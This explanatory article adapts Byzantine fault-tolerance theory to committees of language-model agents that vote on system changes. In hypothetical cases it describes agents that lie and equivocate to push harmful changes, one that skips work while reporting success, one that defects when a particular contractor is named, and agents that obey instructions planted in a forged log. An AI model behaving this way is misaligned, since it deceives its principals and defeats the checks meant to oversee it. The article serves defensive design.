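# Threat models for multi-agent AI systems with Byzantine participants

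## What does a threat model for a group of AI agents have to state?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages while they work on a shared task. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an AI agent as an autonomous system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps state between steps, plans and acts toward goals, and changes things outside itself through software tools or messages to other agents. Operators combine agents to divide up long jobs or to have them check each other's work. Anyone who claims that such a group is reliable has to specify which problems the claim covers. A threat model does this by stating which participants may fail, how many, in what ways and with what powers, and which properties the system must keep despite those failures.

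An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the agent is aligned to the extent that it pursues outcomes its principals want. Chu ranks the sources of an agent's instructions from the developer at the top, through the operator who deploys the agent and the user who gives it tasks, down to the environment, meaning web pages, files and tool output. Text from the environment deserves the least trust, but most agents treat it as if it carried authority. Other agents have no fixed place in this ranking, and how far one agent should believe another depends on the other's role.

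A committee of seven language-model agents might vote on changes to a company's computer systems. When an engineer proposes a change, each agent reads the request, runs whatever checks it can, tells the others what it found, and votes. The change goes ahead once five agents approve it. The rules for who sends what to whom and how votes count are the committee's protocol. Each agent is a participant, or member, with one vote, and any five members who approve form a quorum, a set large enough to decide. All seven agents act for the company, which is their principal.

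Suppose the engineer asks to switch off an old database server. One member might lie, telling three colleagues that it has found a complete backup and the other three that it has found none, so that the committee splits over a fact it could have settled. Researchers in distributed computing call this equivocation. Another member might misread the request, inspect a server with a similar name, and report in good faith that nothing depends on it. Or the server might hold a key that the payroll system needs once a quarter. If all seven agents run on the same model, and that model tends to overlook such dependencies, all seven will follow the protocol and honestly vote to approve the change, and payroll will stop at the end of the quarter.

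### Faults, failures and promises

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary for faults and failures. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault is the established or supposed cause. An error comes between the two and is a wrong piece of the system's internal state, which may or may not reach the outside. When a committee member inspects the wrong server, its misreading is a fault in the committee, and its vote leaves an error in the tally. If three of the others vote against the change, the error never becomes a failure and the server stays on. The definitions nest, so a member's own failure is a fault in the group.

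A group can promise safety properties, which rule out something bad, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made these definitions precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985) by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can undo the violation. For a liveness property, any finite part of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property defined this way is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

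For the committee, "no harmful change goes ahead" is a safety property and "every sound change eventually goes ahead" is a liveness property. The company needs to require both, because a committee that rejects everything satisfies the safety property but is useless. A deadline such as "every request gets an answer within an hour" is also a safety property, because once an hour passes without an answer, nothing later can undo the violation.

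Safety in this technical sense can also be much weaker than what people mean by AI safety. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes that several redundant models vote on critical decisions, and defines safety as the guarantee that no two non-faulty modules decide on different outputs. A group of seven agents would meet this definition even if they all approved a disastrous change.

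### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

A threat model has to state what a faulty member may do. The most demanding assumption is that it may do anything. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport worked out this case for processors that communicate only in pairs, where some unknown subset is faulty and may lie. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. The paper showed that a processor can defeat any traditional three-processor scheme by sending inconsistent information to the others.

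The name came two years later, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which recast the processors as generals camped around an enemy city. The generals must agree on a common plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. Lamport later recalled that he chose a story because he thought the philosophers in Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers puzzle had brought it more attention than it deserved. He first made the generals Albanian, assuming that Albania was so closed that no Albanian would be around to object. Jack Goldberg, a fellow computer scientist, pointed out that Albanians also live outside Albania, so Lamport made the generals Byzantine, though the theory does not draw on Byzantine history.

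A Byzantine participant is one whose behaviour is unrestricted. It may lie, stay silent, collude, or act normally until a critical moment. It need not be hostile. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty input unit that puts a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1, and this unit also fits the definition. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Avižienis and colleagues apply it to failures that different users perceive differently, which is close to equivocation alone.

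### The entries of a threat model

Avižienis and colleagues require a specification to state how often and how badly a service may fail, for named classes of faults and a given environment of use. For a group that has to reach agreement, the theory of distributed computing adds the number of faulty members and a description of the channels between members, so the threat model has six entries in all.

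| Entry | What it settles | The committee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Who belongs to the group and has a vote | Seven language-model agents have one vote each, and five approvals carry a change. |
| Powers | What a faulty member may do | A faulty member is Byzantine and may do anything its access allows, including lying, silence and equivocation. |
| Number | How many members may be faulty | At most two of the seven are Byzantine. |
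| Links | Whether faults have a common cause or plan | The two may collude, but no single cause makes more than two members fail together. |
| Channels | Who can talk to whom, and how reliably | Every member can message every other directly, recipients know the true sender, and an answer that takes longer than ten minutes counts as missing. |
| Surviving property | What must hold regardless | The non-Byzantine members all record the same decision, no harmful change goes ahead, and every sound change eventually does. |

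In the usual notation, the committee has N = 7 participants, of which at most f = 2 are Byzantine, and needs q = 5 votes for a decision. These numbers satisfy the classical bound for groups without signed messages, which requires N > 3f. The company can't use the bound to judge whether it is realistic to assume at most two Byzantine participants.

A threat model has to state what the communication channels guarantee. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives as sent, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that a recipient can detect a missing message. The second assumption fails for a committee whose members all write into one shared text file if one agent can type another's name at the head of a line. Detecting a missing message requires a time limit, which presupposes a known maximum for how long an honest member takes to compose and deliver an answer. That maximum is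 hard to set for agents whose checks may run for one minute or for forty. If messages are unsigned, members also can't tell a broken connection from a failed member, so both count against the number of faults the committee can tolerate. A committee that can tolerate two faults can therefore rely on surviving only one traitor if a connection elsewhere is broken.

Chu describes the adversary behind outside attacks in more detail than the generals' story does. The description covers the attacker's knowledge, goal (to extract data, alter behaviour or halt the service) and position, and whether the attack lasts for one interaction or many sessions. The attacker may be an outsider who can only plant text, a user with limited rights, or someone who can tamper with the models and tools upstream. Position directly affects the entry for links, because an attacker who hides an instruction in a web page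 may capture only the member that reads it, while one who tampers with the underlying model can capture all seven and break the assumption that at most two are faulty.

Of the entries in a threat model, the property that must survive is the one the original theory left least finished. Lamport and colleagues wanted the loyal generals to agree on a plan, and they wanted to prevent a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They did not formalise the second goal, because that would have required defining precisely what a bad plan is. Instead, they relied on majority voting. A few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and Lamport and colleagues reasoned that neither decision could then be called bad.

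That is reasonable for attack or retreat, but not for the payroll server, where an even split may mean only that half of the honest members noticed the danger. If the other three honest members miss it and two traitors vote with them, the change gets five votes and goes ahead. So the company has to state what makes a change harmful, in terms that someone can check.

### Why assume the worst?

The main reason people allow for unrestricted misbehaviour by a commercial language model is that they cannot verify its goals, though the assumption seems extreme. deVadoss and Artzt point to models that feign agreement with their developers' safety rules, and to how little researchers understand about deceptive behaviour. In their view, mathematical proof offers limited help because language models are partly random, so verification gives statistical assurance at best, and it scales poorly to large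 systems.

A designer who assumes Byzantine faults doesn't have to specify why a member misbehaves. A member may vote wrongly because it is pursuing its own aim, because its memory is corrupt, or because it obeyed an instruction in a planted document, and the same protocol has to work in every case. The assumption also covers an agent that behaves well in every test and defects on a single vote. Without it, the designer has to choose which of many kinds of fault to guard against. Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 likely combinations of fault characteristics and expect that others may turn up.

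deVadoss and Artzt accordingly propose 3f + 1 models to tolerate f faulty ones, preferably models of different design from different vendors, with no action until a quorum agrees. Their paper is an argument for a design and reports no experiment. It also leaves a difficulty in place. A company that cannot tell whether one agent is misaligned has no obvious ground for saying that at most two of seven are. The worst-case assumption removes the need to know what a faulty member will do, but someone still has to defend the number.

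### Too pessimistic, and not pessimistic enough

Critics can fairly object that planning for the worst case takes too many resources to be useful. Lamport and colleagues judged that reliability against arbitrary malfunction inherently requires a lot of resources, and saw only one way to reduce that requirement, which is to assume that failures take a milder form. Designers often assume, for instance, that a computer may stop responding but will never respond incorrectly. Under the 3f + 1 rule, tolerating one faulty AI model takes four models and tolerating two takes seven, in addition to the messages between them.

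The committee also fails to pass some sound changes. If two members stay silent, all five of the others must approve a change for it to pass, so a single honest member who misreads a sound change can block it.

Avižienis and colleagues list the unjustified choice of very high requirements among the faults that a specification may contain. Their example is AAS, a planned replacement for the ageing air traffic control systems of the United States. Its initial specification allowed three seconds of complete outage per year, which a new contract in 1994 relaxed to five minutes. The project wasted $1.5 billion, though they cite its collapse as a case of organisational incompetence. The Byzantine assumption can still be justified, and Lamport and colleagues held that milder assumptions are not available where a system needs extremely high reliability. A committee of agents that reviews spelling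 corrections on a website doesn't need seven members and a worst-case assumption, but both are easier to justify if the committee can delete customer records.

The assumption is also too optimistic, because it covers any behavior by f members but requires all the others to do their part correctly. In the payroll case, no member was Byzantine and the company still lost its payroll. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a solution to the generals' problem can ensure that all processors use the same input value but cannot make a meaningless input meaningful. deVadoss and Artzt concede the same about AI models. If the majority shares a bias or a flawed objective, they write, the group may "consistently agree on a bad decision", and the guarantee no longer holds once a single flaw affects more than f modules. Counting all seven members as Byzantine in such a case doesn't help, because f then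 equals N and no voting rule works.

Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a service meets its specification but is unacceptable to its users, and they locate the fault in the specification. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may dispute whether it was one. The company would learn of the missing key when the salaries did not arrive, despite having seven correctly recorded approvals on file. To cover that case, its threat model has to include assumptions about how well the honest members judge and how often they misjudge together, since neither follows from a limit on the number of traitors.

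## How many traitors can a group tolerate, and why?

The bound N > 3f, which lets the committee of seven tolerate two Byzantine members, comes from the problem of getting one member's report to all the others intact. Lamport and colleagues describe this as a commander sending an order to his lieutenants, where any of them, including the commander, may be traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

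In the committee, the member that inspected the database server plays the commander, and its "order" is its finding that a complete backup exists. Each of the seven members takes a turn as commander for its own finding and vote. At the end, every honest (here, non-Byzantine) member holds the same list of seven values, which Pease and colleagues call interactive consistency. A traitor's entry may be nonsense, but it must be the same in every honest member's list. If the honest members all apply the same rule to the list, they reach the same decision.

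### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose a commander and two lieutenants can only attack or retreat. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. When the lieutenants compare notes, Lieutenant 2, a traitor, claims that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 now has an order to attack and Lieutenant 2's report of an order to retreat. Since the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack.

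Now suppose the commander is the traitor and both lieutenants are loyal. The commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on his order. Lieutenant 1 again has an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat. He cannot tell from these messages whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying, so any rule he follows must give the same answer as before, and he attacks.

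Lieutenant 2 is in the reverse position, with an order to retreat and a report from Lieutenant 1 of an order to attack. He would hear the same thing if a loyal commander had ordered a retreat and Lieutenant 1 were lying, so he has to retreat. One loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats, and no rule could have prevented this.

Lamport and colleagues present this argument but advise readers to distrust it, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results about such algorithms. Pease and colleagues give the rigorous proof in their 1980 paper. They allow the three participants to exchange messages forever, including reports of reports ("he told me that you told him"). The extra rounds don't help, because the traitor can keep sending each loyal participant messages consistent with the other loyal one being the liar.

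The result that three generals cannot tolerate one traitor extends to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let six members tolerate two traitors. Three generals could run it by each playing two members. One traitor among the three would then control only two of the six members, so the protocol would still work, which contradicts the three-general result. The same grouping rules out every protocol for 3f or fewer members with f traitors.

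Approximate agreement doesn't lower the required share of loyal participants either. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another and of the time a loyal commander gives. More than two thirds of them must still be loyal. A committee that only had to agree on a risk score to within a few points would face the same limit.

### What a fourth general adds

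With three lieutenants, the loyal ones can outvote a single liar. In Lamport and colleagues' oral-messages algorithm, the commander sends his order to each lieutenant, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Every lieutenant then has three values, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. A missing message counts as "retreat", and so does the lack of a majority.

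Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2, and whatever Lieutenant 3 sends. Two of his three values are correct, so he attacks, and Lieutenant 2 attacks for the same reason.

If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal. Say he sends "attack" to two of them and "retreat" to the third. Each lieutenant truthfully passes on his order, so all three have two attacks and one retreat, and all three attack. Any other combination of orders would also give them identical sets of values, and so identical decisions.

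The lieutenants may not learn who the traitor was. A lieutenant who receives two "attack" messages and one "retreat" message can't tell whether the commander sent inconsistent orders or another lieutenant misreported the order. Pease and colleagues note that the lieutenants can agree without knowing this. A company that wants to remove a lying agent from its committee therefore needs evidence beyond the committee's agreement.

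Two traitors make the relaying step unsafe, because a lying lieutenant can give different colleagues different accounts of what he received. Each lieutenant therefore distributes his report as if he were a commander, using the one-traitor version of the algorithm among the remaining members. For one finding in the committee of seven, this takes 6 messages in the first round, 30 in the second and 120 in the third. Sharing all seven findings takes 1,092 messages, although members can bundle many of them. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong found procedures in which the number of messages grows much more slowly with the size of the group. They also proved that no procedure can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds if it must tolerate f traitors, so a committee that allows for two traitors needs at least three rounds.

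### Why the committee needs five votes

A counting argument leads to the same bound and also determines how many votes a decision should take. Any two quorums of q members, drawn from a group of N, have at least 2q − N members in common. If all of those shared members are Byzantine, each can equivocate by voting for the change in front of some colleagues and against it in front of others, and the group can reach two opposite decisions. If more than f members are shared, at least one of them is honest, and an honest member votes only once. Conflicting decisions are therefore impossible if

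2q − N > f.

The group must also be able to decide when all f Byzantine members stay silent, so a quorum can't be larger than the number of members who remain:

q ≤ N − f.

Putting the largest permitted quorum, N − f, into the overlap condition gives 2(N − f) − N > f, which simplifies to N > 3f. Since N and f are whole numbers, N must be at least 3f + 1.

With N = 7, f = 2 and q = 5, any two quorums share at least three members, of whom at most two are traitors, and five members remain if two stay silent. Two opposing quorums would need ten votes, but five honest members cast only five and two traitors who vote both ways cast four. If a quorum needed only four votes, the traitors could complete one with two honest members who approve and another with two who reject. If it needed six, two silent members could block every decision. No quorum size works for a committee of six with two traitors,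 because the overlap condition requires five votes and only four members may answer. Tolerating three traitors requires ten members and a quorum of seven.

Pease and colleagues already relied on this overlap. Their general procedure looks for a set of more than (N + f)/2 members whose reports all match. In a group of seven with two traitors, that means at least five members.

The overlap only rules out a conflict between decisions that each have a quorum. Suppose three honest members approve a change and two reject it, and the committee treats a change as rejected if five approvals don't arrive in time. If the two traitors send their approvals to only one honest member, that member counts five approvals and records the change as approved, while the other four honest members count three and record it as rejected. To prevent this, the members can distribute every vote by the generals' procedure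 before anyone counts, so that they all count the same seven votes.

### Signed messages

The argument about three generals depends on a lieutenant's ability to lie about what the commander said. Unforgeable signatures prevent such lies, and Lamport and colleagues show that three generals can then cope with one traitor. If the commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other, the lieutenants forward their orders to each other. Each then has two contradictory orders signed by the commander, so both know the commander is a traitor and apply the same fixed rule for conflicting orders, such as retreating.

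In a larger group, each lieutenant who receives a new order signs it and passes it on, for f + 1 rounds. An order that arrives in the last round carries f + 1 signatures. With at most f traitors, at least one signature belongs to a loyal general, who will already have sent the order to everyone who had not signed it. All loyal generals therefore end up with the same orders. The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives Dolev and Strong's version, in which one member's message reaches all honest members consistently for any number of traitors below N. This requires a synchronous network, meaning one with a known limit on message delay, and signatures that everyone can check.

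A group needs an honest majority to ensure that it adopts any decision all its honest members favour. If half the members are Byzantine, they can act like honest members who hold the opposite view, and nobody can tell which half to follow. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes protocols that reach this limit, tolerating f faulty members among 2f + 1. By that measure, a committee of seven could tolerate three traitors. But if all three stayed silent, only four members would be left to approve a change, so the company would have to lower the number of approvals required from five to four. Three traitors would then need only one mistaken colleague to get a harmful change through.

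Signatures also reduce the need for direct connections. For seven members with two traitors, the unsigned algorithm of Lamport and colleagues requires a direct line between every pair. With signatures, any two loyal members only need to be connected through a chain of loyal ones. Signed messages also need sequence numbers. Without them, a Byzantine agent could copy a colleague's signed approval of last week's change and present it as approval of today's. A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the message is true.

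### How long to wait for a silent member

An asynchronous network has no limit on message delays, so members can't tell whether a silent member has crashed or is only slow. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in such a network if even one member may crash. This holds even if no member lies and the network eventually delivers every message exactly once.

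The proof concerns undecided situations, in which both outcomes are still possible. At least one starting situation must be undecided. Otherwise, changing one member's input at a time could turn a start that leads to "no" into one that leads to "yes", and at some step a single member's input would flip the outcome. If that member crashed at once, the others couldn't tell the two starts apart and would have to decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided situation, the network can deliver messages in an order that includes the oldest waiting message and still leaves the outcome open. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives and nobody decides. No member fails in that run, and the group stalls only because its protocol must allow for a possible failure.

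The theorem concerns liveness, since a group that never decides cannot make inconsistent decisions. To address the problem in practice, Fischer and colleagues suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or protocols that reach a decision with probability 1 instead of certainty.

Three years later, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied networks between these extremes. In a partially synchronous network, either delays have a limit that nobody knows, or a known limit holds only after some unknown moment. Their protocols never let honest members disagree, however badly the network behaves, and they reach a decision once it has behaved well for long enough. The smallest group that can tolerate f faulty members depends on the kind of fault and on the timing.

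| What faulty members may do | Synchronous network | Partially synchronous network | Asynchronous network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No minimum | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Anything, but messages carry signatures | No minimum for sharing one member's report; 2f + 1 for a joint decision | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Anything, and messages are unsigned | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

Signatures don't reduce the number of members needed in a partially synchronous network. In a synchronous network, members can wait to decide until everyone has had time to forward the signed votes, which exposes anyone who voted twice. Without a known limit on message delay, a member may have to decide after hearing from only N − f members, itself included. The f silent members may be honest but slow, and f of those who answered may be Byzantine. The quorum argument is based on this possibility and doesn't depend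 on anyone forging a message.

Dwork and colleagues reject setting a time limit and treating every late sender as faulty. If the limit is too short, all members may soon count as faulty, and the guarantee does not cover what faulty members decide. Under the committee's ten-minute limit, three honest agents that each run a forty-minute check would count as three faults, exceeding the allowance of two before any traitor has acted.

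### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) built on these ideas with a protocol fast enough for everyday use. It runs a service, such as a file server, as 3f + 1 copies called replicas, which must carry out the same requests in the same order. Safety doesn't depend on timing, and liveness requires only that message delays don't keep growing faster than the replicas' waiting times.

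One replica, the primary, proposes the order of requests, and the others act as backups. In the pre-prepare phase, the primary gives a request a sequence number and sends this assignment to all backups. In the prepare phase, each backup that accepts the assignment announces this to all the other replicas. With seven replicas and f = 2, a replica treats the request as prepared once it has the primary's assignment and four matching announcements from backups, so five replicas support the assignment. Two different requests can't both be prepared under the same number, because at least one honest replica would have to accept both. A primary that sends conflicting assignments can therefore delay the group, but it can't make honest replicas disagree on the order.

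The commit phase protects this result if the primary is replaced. Each replica that has prepared the request announces this, and a replica carries out the request once it has collected five such announcements and finished all earlier requests. If a backup waits too long for a request, it calls for a new primary, which must collect reports from five replicas before it takes over. If an honest replica has carried out a request, at least three honest replicas had prepared it, and any five reports include at least one from those three. The new primary therefore learns of the request, and the backups check that it has kept the old number. The role rotates among the replicas, so at most f faulty primaries can serve in a row, and the waiting time doubles with each failed attempt.

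The client (whoever sent the request) accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of them must be honest. In the committee's case, the software that switches off the server would wait for three matching reports of the decision.

Castro and Liskov used the protocol in a replicated file system, which ran only 3% slower than a standard one without replicas. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* reports that a later version, tested with four and with seven replicas, ranged from 2% faster to 24% slower than ordinary file systems. Byzantine agreement can therefore be practical where the underlying work takes little computation to repeat, but these figures do not include the computation needed to run seven language models on every request.

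### What the guarantee covers

If the theory's assumptions hold, all honest members record the same decision, and each honest member's report reaches the others as it was sent. The decision can still be wrong, because an honest member's mistaken report also reaches the others unchanged.

The replicas in Castro and Liskov's protocol don't check whether a request is sensible. If a faulty client writes garbage into a shared file, the replicas will store it consistently, so the system relies on access rules to limit what each client can request. The protocol also doesn't protect secrets, because a single faulty replica can leak whatever it can read. This matters for a committee whose members can all open customer records.

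In the theory, honest members must also follow the protocol exactly, which includes relaying messages truthfully, voting once and remembering how they voted. A language-model agent that loses track of its vote during a long exchange and then votes the other way has equivocated unintentionally and counts toward f, as a traitor would.

Honest replicas must also be deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and requests always produce the same results. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so seven copies of one model may give seven different answers to the same question. Castro and Liskov faced a small version of this problem with file timestamps, because replicas' clocks differ slightly. In one of their solutions, the primary collects values from 2f + 1 replicas, and every replica applies the same calculation to them, such as taking the median. If at most two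 of five values are faulty, the median can't fall outside the range of the honest ones. The committee can handle votes in a similar way, by recording them first and then applying a fixed rule, but it can't take the median of written risk assessments.

The set of members must be fixed and known, and in the basic theory no more than f of them may turn faulty over the whole life of the system. Castro and Liskov's later version restores replicas at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects them, so the limit applies only within a window that can be as short as a few minutes. Faults that spread from one member to another could still exceed the limit within that window.

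The limit of f is believable only if members fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend that replicas run different versions of the software on different operating systems, with different passwords and administrators. They see little benefit in any kind of replication when failures are strongly correlated, as in the payroll case.

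## How do misaligned, incompetent and benign participants differ in a threat model?

The bound N > 3f depends on how many members depart from the protocol, not why, but a company repairing its committee after a bad decision needs to know the reason. It might revoke the access of a member that lied, retrain one that keeps misreading requests, and change nothing about a third member that relied on a forged report.

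A misaligned participant pursues an outcome that its principals do not want. An incompetent participant tries to do its task and gets it wrong. A benign participant is aligned and competent enough for its task. These categories describe a participant's aims and abilities, while the fault classes of distributed computing describe the messages it sends, so a participant's category does not determine its fault class. For example, a misaligned participant that recommends sabotage in the same words to every colleague breaks no rule of the protocol, while an incompetent participant that forgets its vote and then casts the opposite one has equivocated.

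"Competent enough" has to be defined by an error rate, because no member judges every request correctly. If the company accepts one wrong judgement in fifty, a member that errs at that rate is benign, and one that errs on one request in five is incompetent. The label describes a member's record over many requests, so a single wrong vote is rarely enough to assign it.

### Four hard cases

A member that inspects the wrong server once and reports in good faith may still be benign, but one that makes this mistake every week is incompetent. Both share the company's aim, so a better tool for looking up servers may be all they need.

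An agent that withholds effort can produce the same report. For example, it might skip a forty-minute search and say that it found no dependencies. If it could have searched but avoided the work, it counts as misaligned even if it didn't want to cause damage, because it was trying to finish the task with little effort, which the company did not want. If the company had capped its running time at five minutes, the fault lies in the company's settings. An agent might also skip the search because it wants a harmful change to pass. The report alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

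Another member votes soundly on hundreds of requests but approves a harmful one when it names a particular contractor. If the member was always disposed to do this, it was misaligned from the start, even though its record until then looked benign. The Byzantine definition already covers this case. If misalignment appears only in certain circumstances, such as when other members misbehave, the threat model has to specify those circumstances.

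The last case is a loyal member that receives false data. Someone replaces the backup log with a forgery, and the member reads it correctly and reports a backup that does not exist. The member is benign, and the fault is in the log. But if the forged log also contains an instruction to approve the change, and the member obeys, it is pursuing the forger's goal during that request. The company should then treat it as misaligned while the attack lasts, though retraining it may matter less than controlling what it reads. If all seven members consult the same log, the whole committee can be wrong even if no member is misaligned or incompetent.

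### A "benign fault" is something else

In distributed computing, a benign fault is usually a crash, after which a member sends nothing, or an omission, in which it fails to send some messages. "Benign" describes the fault, not the member. An aligned and capable agent commits a benign fault when its provider has an outage during a vote, and so does a misaligned agent that stays silent to block a security update.

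Designers separate crashes from lies because a system needs fewer members to tolerate crashes (five instead of seven for two faults in a partially synchronous network). Which faults to expect depends on the setting. In *Basilic*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022) note that machines in a data centre sit behind a firewall and are more likely to crash than to be taken over by an attacker. They expect the opposite on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain jointly. Participants there can steal valuable assets by causing a disagreement, and they seldom go silent because they earn rewards, which leads their owners to watch them continuously.

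### Members that cooperate only while it pays

Some participants follow the rules only when doing so is in their interest, and neither crashes nor arbitrary faults describe this behavior. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) studies services that run on machines with different owners and no central authority. In one example, students in a dormitory store backups of one another's files, and each student could save disk space by quietly discarding other people's data. If every cheat counts as Byzantine, every member may be faulty (f = N), and no protocol can work. If the designer instead assumes that everyone is selfish but rational, one broken machine that acts against its own interest can bring the service down.

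The BAR model has three classes. Altruistic members follow the protocol even when they would gain by departing from it. Rational members depart from it if and only if that increases their net benefit, according to a utility function (a numerical measure of what a member gains and loses) that the designer knows. Byzantine members may do anything, including maximising a utility function that the designer does not know. The strictest protocols make following the rules exactly the best choice for every rational member. Others keep their safety and liveness properties even when rational members take shortcuts.

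Signatures make some cheating easy to punish. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later returns signed but incorrect data, the two signed messages prove that it cheated. Silence is harder to punish, because a third party can't tell whether the accused failed to send a message or the accuser is lying about it. Aiyer and colleagues use incentives that don't require a third party to decide who is at fault. Members refuse service to another member that hasn't sent what it owed them, and they impose extra work, which the paper calls penance, on one that answers late. When a member can choose between sending a helpful message and an unhelpful one, the protocol makes both take the same resources, so nobody gains by choosing the unhelpful one. Their prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes and could recover the data after three of them failed.

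The model assumes that at most (N − 2)/3 of its N members are Byzantine, and all the rest may be selfish. Tolerating two Byzantine members therefore requires eight members in total, one more than the classical bound requires.

BAR fits a group whose agents act for different companies. Each agent may be perfectly aligned with its own principal and still leave the shared work to others, so "misaligned" has no clear meaning until someone specifies whose wishes count. The committee of seven has a single principal, and the agent that skips searches is the closest it has to a rational member. To treat that agent as rational, the company would have to know what the agent gains by skipping them. If the agent's utility function is unknown, Aiyer and colleagues would classify it as Byzantine, as they do selfish members that collude.

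### Coalitions and unexpected aims

Game theorists usually ask whether a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This test does not cover players who change together. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of slides, gives an example in which every player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each receives 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two receive 2 and the others receive nothing. In every other case, nobody receives anything. When all choose 0, a player who switches to 1 alone loses their payoff, but two who switch together double theirs.

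Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call an equilibrium k-resilient if no member of a coalition of up to k players can gain when the coalition deviates. They also allow for players whose aims the designer has misjudged. Their example is the file-sharing network Gnutella, where a selfish user should share nothing. Almost 70% of users did this, but the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. A strategy is t-immune if up to t unpredictable players can do anything without making the others worse off. It is (k, t)-robust if a coalition of up to k still can't gain by deviating, whatever those players do.

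They apply these ideas to secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a secret into n pieces so that any m of them reveal it and fewer reveal nothing. A player may want to collect everyone else's pieces and withhold its own. To discourage this, a trusted mediator deals new pieces each round. The pieces encode the real secret with probability α and are otherwise worthless, and the players learn which only after exchanging them. If anyone withholds a piece, the game ends for good.

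Suppose a secret is worth 1 to a player if everyone learns it, 4 if only that player does, and 0 if that player doesn't. Holding back a piece yields 4α on average, so the player gains nothing by it as long as α is at most 1/4. The same reasoning applies to any coalition of fewer than m players. Abraham and colleagues then show how the players can replace the mediator with a cryptographic computation among themselves.

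A designer who can use cryptography and knows the players' payoffs needs fewer players to share a secret. If the players include a coalition of k players and t other, unpredictable players, the total must be roughly more than k + 2t. Without cryptography or known payoffs, the simplest proposed method needs more than 3(k + t). For a coalition of two and one unpredictable player, the requirement rises from five players to ten, which is also the classical requirement for tolerating three Byzantine members. These results assume a synchronous network, and the lower requirement also depends on knowing the payoffs, which nobody has yet been able to determine for a language model.

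### Seven members or ten

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli classify faults by the property they threaten. A deceitful member sends conflicting messages that could lead honest members to different decisions, but otherwise follows the protocol. A benign fault, in their wider use of the term, is any fault that never involves such messages, so it can only delay a decision. Examples include crashes, omissions and invalid messages that everyone discards. A Byzantine member can commit both kinds of fault and is not limited to them. For example, a member that sends conflicting votes and then crashes is Byzantine, because it fits neither of the narrower classes.

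Let f, d and b be the numbers of Byzantine, deceitful and benign faulty members. The two conditions on quorum size keep their form, but deceitful members count only in the first and benign faulty ones only in the second:

2q − N > f + d and q ≤ N − f − b.

Together they give

N > 3f + d + 2b.

With no deceitful or benign faults, this condition reduces to the familiar N > 3f. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that no protocol in a partially synchronous network can tolerate more faults than the condition allows, and their own protocols reach that limit.

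If the committee expects one fault of each class, the right-hand side is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, so seven members suffice and a decision needs five votes. If it treats all three faulty members as Byzantine, it needs ten members and seven votes. The existing committee could tolerate three faulty members instead of two if it knew there would be one of each class.

The number of votes required determines which faults a committee of seven tolerates. Byzantine members count in both of the right-hand columns.

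| Votes needed (q) | Members that may vote both ways | Members that may never answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

A group needs fewer members to tolerate a deceitful member than a silent one because the deceitful member leaves evidence. Members sign their messages and compare what they have received, and two conflicting votes signed by the same member prove fraud. In the example with one fault of each class, suppose the Byzantine and benign faulty members stay silent while the deceitful one votes both ways. Once the honest members compare votes, they expel the deceitful member and lower the number of votes required from five to four, which the four honest members can supply. They can't expel the silent members in the same way because an honest member with a slow connection would look the same.

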